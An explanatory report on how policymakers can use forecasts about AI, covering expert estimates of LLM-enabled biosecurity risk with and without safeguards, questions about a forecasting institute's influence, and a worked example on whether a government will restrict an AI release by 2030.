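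### Comparing a risk with and without safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, came closer to a choice governments face. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They answered again assuming that language models had reached certain abilities, and again assuming that governments and companies had adopted safeguards.

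*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a median expert forecast of 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. According to *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, the forecasts fell back close to the starting level when experts assumed safeguards that included protections built into AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material. Further research with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, indicated that AI already had some of the abilities that had raised the forecasts.

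An official can use these figures to estimate how much safeguards are worth. Multiplying the increase of 1.2 percentage points by at least 100,000 deaths gives at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. If safeguards removed the whole increase, and the government valued each death avoided at $10 million, it could justify spending up to $12 billion a year. This calculation assumes that the median is correct and that the safeguards would work as well as the experts expected. But a $100 million screening program would still be worth its cost even if the experts had overestimated the benefit a hundredfold.

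Events are unlikely to reveal such an overestimate. The chance of a year without an epidemic is 99.7% if the annual risk is 0.3% and 98.5% if it is 1.5%, so one quiet year provides almost no evidence about which figure was right.

Laboratory results provide a faster check on part of the reasoning. The organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether access to language models improved people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than experts in biosecurity and virology. Most forecasters then slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028. They also agreed more closely after seeing the trial results and one another's forecasts. They expected the risk of an outbreak to double if a later trial found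 that AI multiplied people's success by five.

The study compared policies and provided a test result that should raise or lower concern. No specific public decision is known to have followed from it.

### Influence that outsiders can't check

The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive has responded to doubts about its influence by saying that the most important cases are confidential. By this account, its forecasts have informed AI companies' policies on when to add safeguards, and it has advised senior US national security officials. It has also given presentations to, or kept in contact with, bodies such as the Congressional Budget Office and Britain's science and technology department. Outsiders can't tell from this whether a forecast changed a decision, supported one that officials had already made, or made one worse. The institute accepts that a bare claim of influence isn't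 enough, and says it has shared details with its funders.

The best public example of a forecasting tournament influencing a decision is a grant program from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which invited researchers to apply for funding to create better AI benchmarks. Forecasts from the 2022 tournament had suggested that AI would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks, and that this would do little to settle disagreements about AI's effects. The institute was told that the tournament helped to inspire the grants, and the funder's public description of them cites the tournament. This is stronger evidence of influence than a citation alone. But the same funder pays for much of the institute's work, and the decision was about what to research, not how to regulate AI.

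The institute also argues that critics should compare it with organisations that publish general data, such as Epoch AI, which help many users a little each. It says governments and philanthropists will spend billions of dollars on AI policy, so spending a small fraction of that on better forecasts could be worthwhile even if few decisions change. That is a sensible argument for funding some forecasting, but it would justify almost any modest research budget. The chief executive concedes that the institute has so far had much less influence than hoped, partly because it is difficult to fit conditional forecasts to the choices officials actually face.

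Forecasters could collect better evidence by asking officials to write down what they plan to do, showing them the forecast and its reasons, and then asking again. To protect secrets, a funder could publish how often the plans changed without naming the officials or the subjects.

### Will a government restrict an AI release by 2030?

A British government official deciding whether to prepare for governments blocking new AI models might want to know whether the US, Britain or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. She could look for a market price, a crowd forecast and a panel report.

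| What she can check | Market price | Crowd forecast | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | US government removes another major AI model from public access in 2026 | US Congress passes a bill regulating AI before 2026 | US, UK or EU restricts an AI system's first public release on safety grounds |
| Estimate | 44% on July 4, 2026 | History of the crowd's estimate | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030, 75% by 2034 |
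| Forecasters | Unnamed traders, with about $6,100 in open offers | Usernames and accuracy rankings | Experts and superforecasters, with the same median for 2030 |
| Reasons | None required | Background to the question, but no comments | Summary of arguments for an early and a late restriction |

The price comes from Polymarket and the crowd question from the archive of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Only the panel answered her question. The 44% price isn't directly comparable to the panel's 25% by 2028, because the contract counts models that are already on sale, and the government had suspended access to two of those a few weeks before. She also can't tell from the price why traders moved it. The crowd question counted only laws, not orders from the president or a department.

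She might find a better market. The rules of one question, reproduced on the site Mantic, count a legally required restriction on a model that a company is still testing, but not a recommendation that the company chose to follow. A price on that question would be closer to what she needs, but she would still have to check how many people were trading and which governments the question covered.

The panel's answer, from the Forecasting Research Institute's May and June 2026 survey, gives a policymaker more to examine. Panellists who expected an early restriction noted that Anthropic had voluntarily held back its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to act. They thought the most likely first trigger was Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which gives regulators new powers from August 2026. Those who expected a later restriction argued that companies'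 own caution makes government action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology after its release.

A policymaker can check each of these points. She can read Article 93 and ask a lawyer whether it allows regulators to stop a release or only to act afterwards. The June suspension of Anthropic's models supports both sides a little. It showed that a government would act on security grounds, but it came after the release, as the second group would have expected. Because of that timing, it didn't count as fulfilling the forecast, though a careless reader of the headlines might think it had. The institute said it would watch how the government treated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for a case that would count.

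The panel's summary doesn't show how many panellists held each view or how much weight they gave each argument. A policymaker also can't check the panel's record on government decisions about AI, because few forecasting questions about those decisions have resolved.

She can use the three dates to revise the forecast if nothing happens. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance of a restriction by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2030. If 2028 passes without a restriction or any other relevant news, the estimate for 2030 should fall to about 33%, which is (50 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25).

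Suppose it would cost her department £4 million to hire and train people to test new models, and a restriction that caught it unprepared would cost £10 million. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of a restriction is above 40%, so the panel's median of 50% slightly favors it. If the legal advice on Article 93 persuades her that the chance is only 35%, she should wait. The reasons would then have changed the decision she would have made from the median alone.

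She can't tell from any of this whether Britain should restrict a release. The 50% is a forecast of what governments, including her own, will do. To decide whether a restriction is wise, she would need forecasts of the harm with and without it, as in the biosecurity study, along with an assessment of its downsides.

### Which method suits which question

An official with a small budget should first check whether someone has already answered a question close enough to hers. If not, the best method depends mainly on when the answer will be known and whether she needs a probability, an explanation or a comparison of policies.

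| What the official wants to know | Where to start | What to check or ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a much-reported event, such as a shutdown or new tariff, will happen within months | A busy real-money market | Exact rules, the gap between buying and selling offers, and whether a few people dominate trading |
| Whether a less-reported event will happen within a year or so | A small team of forecasters with good records, or a well-tested AI forecaster | Written reasons, past accuracy, and how much the forecast relies on a market price |
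| How capable AI will be in one to three years | Forecasters with a record on AI, compared with simple trend lines | Whether they have underestimated similar progress before |
| Whether a safeguard would reduce a risk | Experts and superforecasters who estimate the risk with and without it | The causes they assume, the spread of answers, and early results that would change them |
| How likely a catastrophe is by 2100 | A panel that includes people who disagree, with reciprocal scoring if the organiser wants an incentive | Each side's estimate and reasons, and not only the overall median |
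| Which dangers nobody has asked about yet | An open-ended briefing from forecasters with good records | Evidence for each warning, and a question that could test it soon |
| What to do about a broad problem | A briefing that breaks it into smaller and conditional questions | Costs, the probability at which action becomes worthwhile, and who will make the decision |
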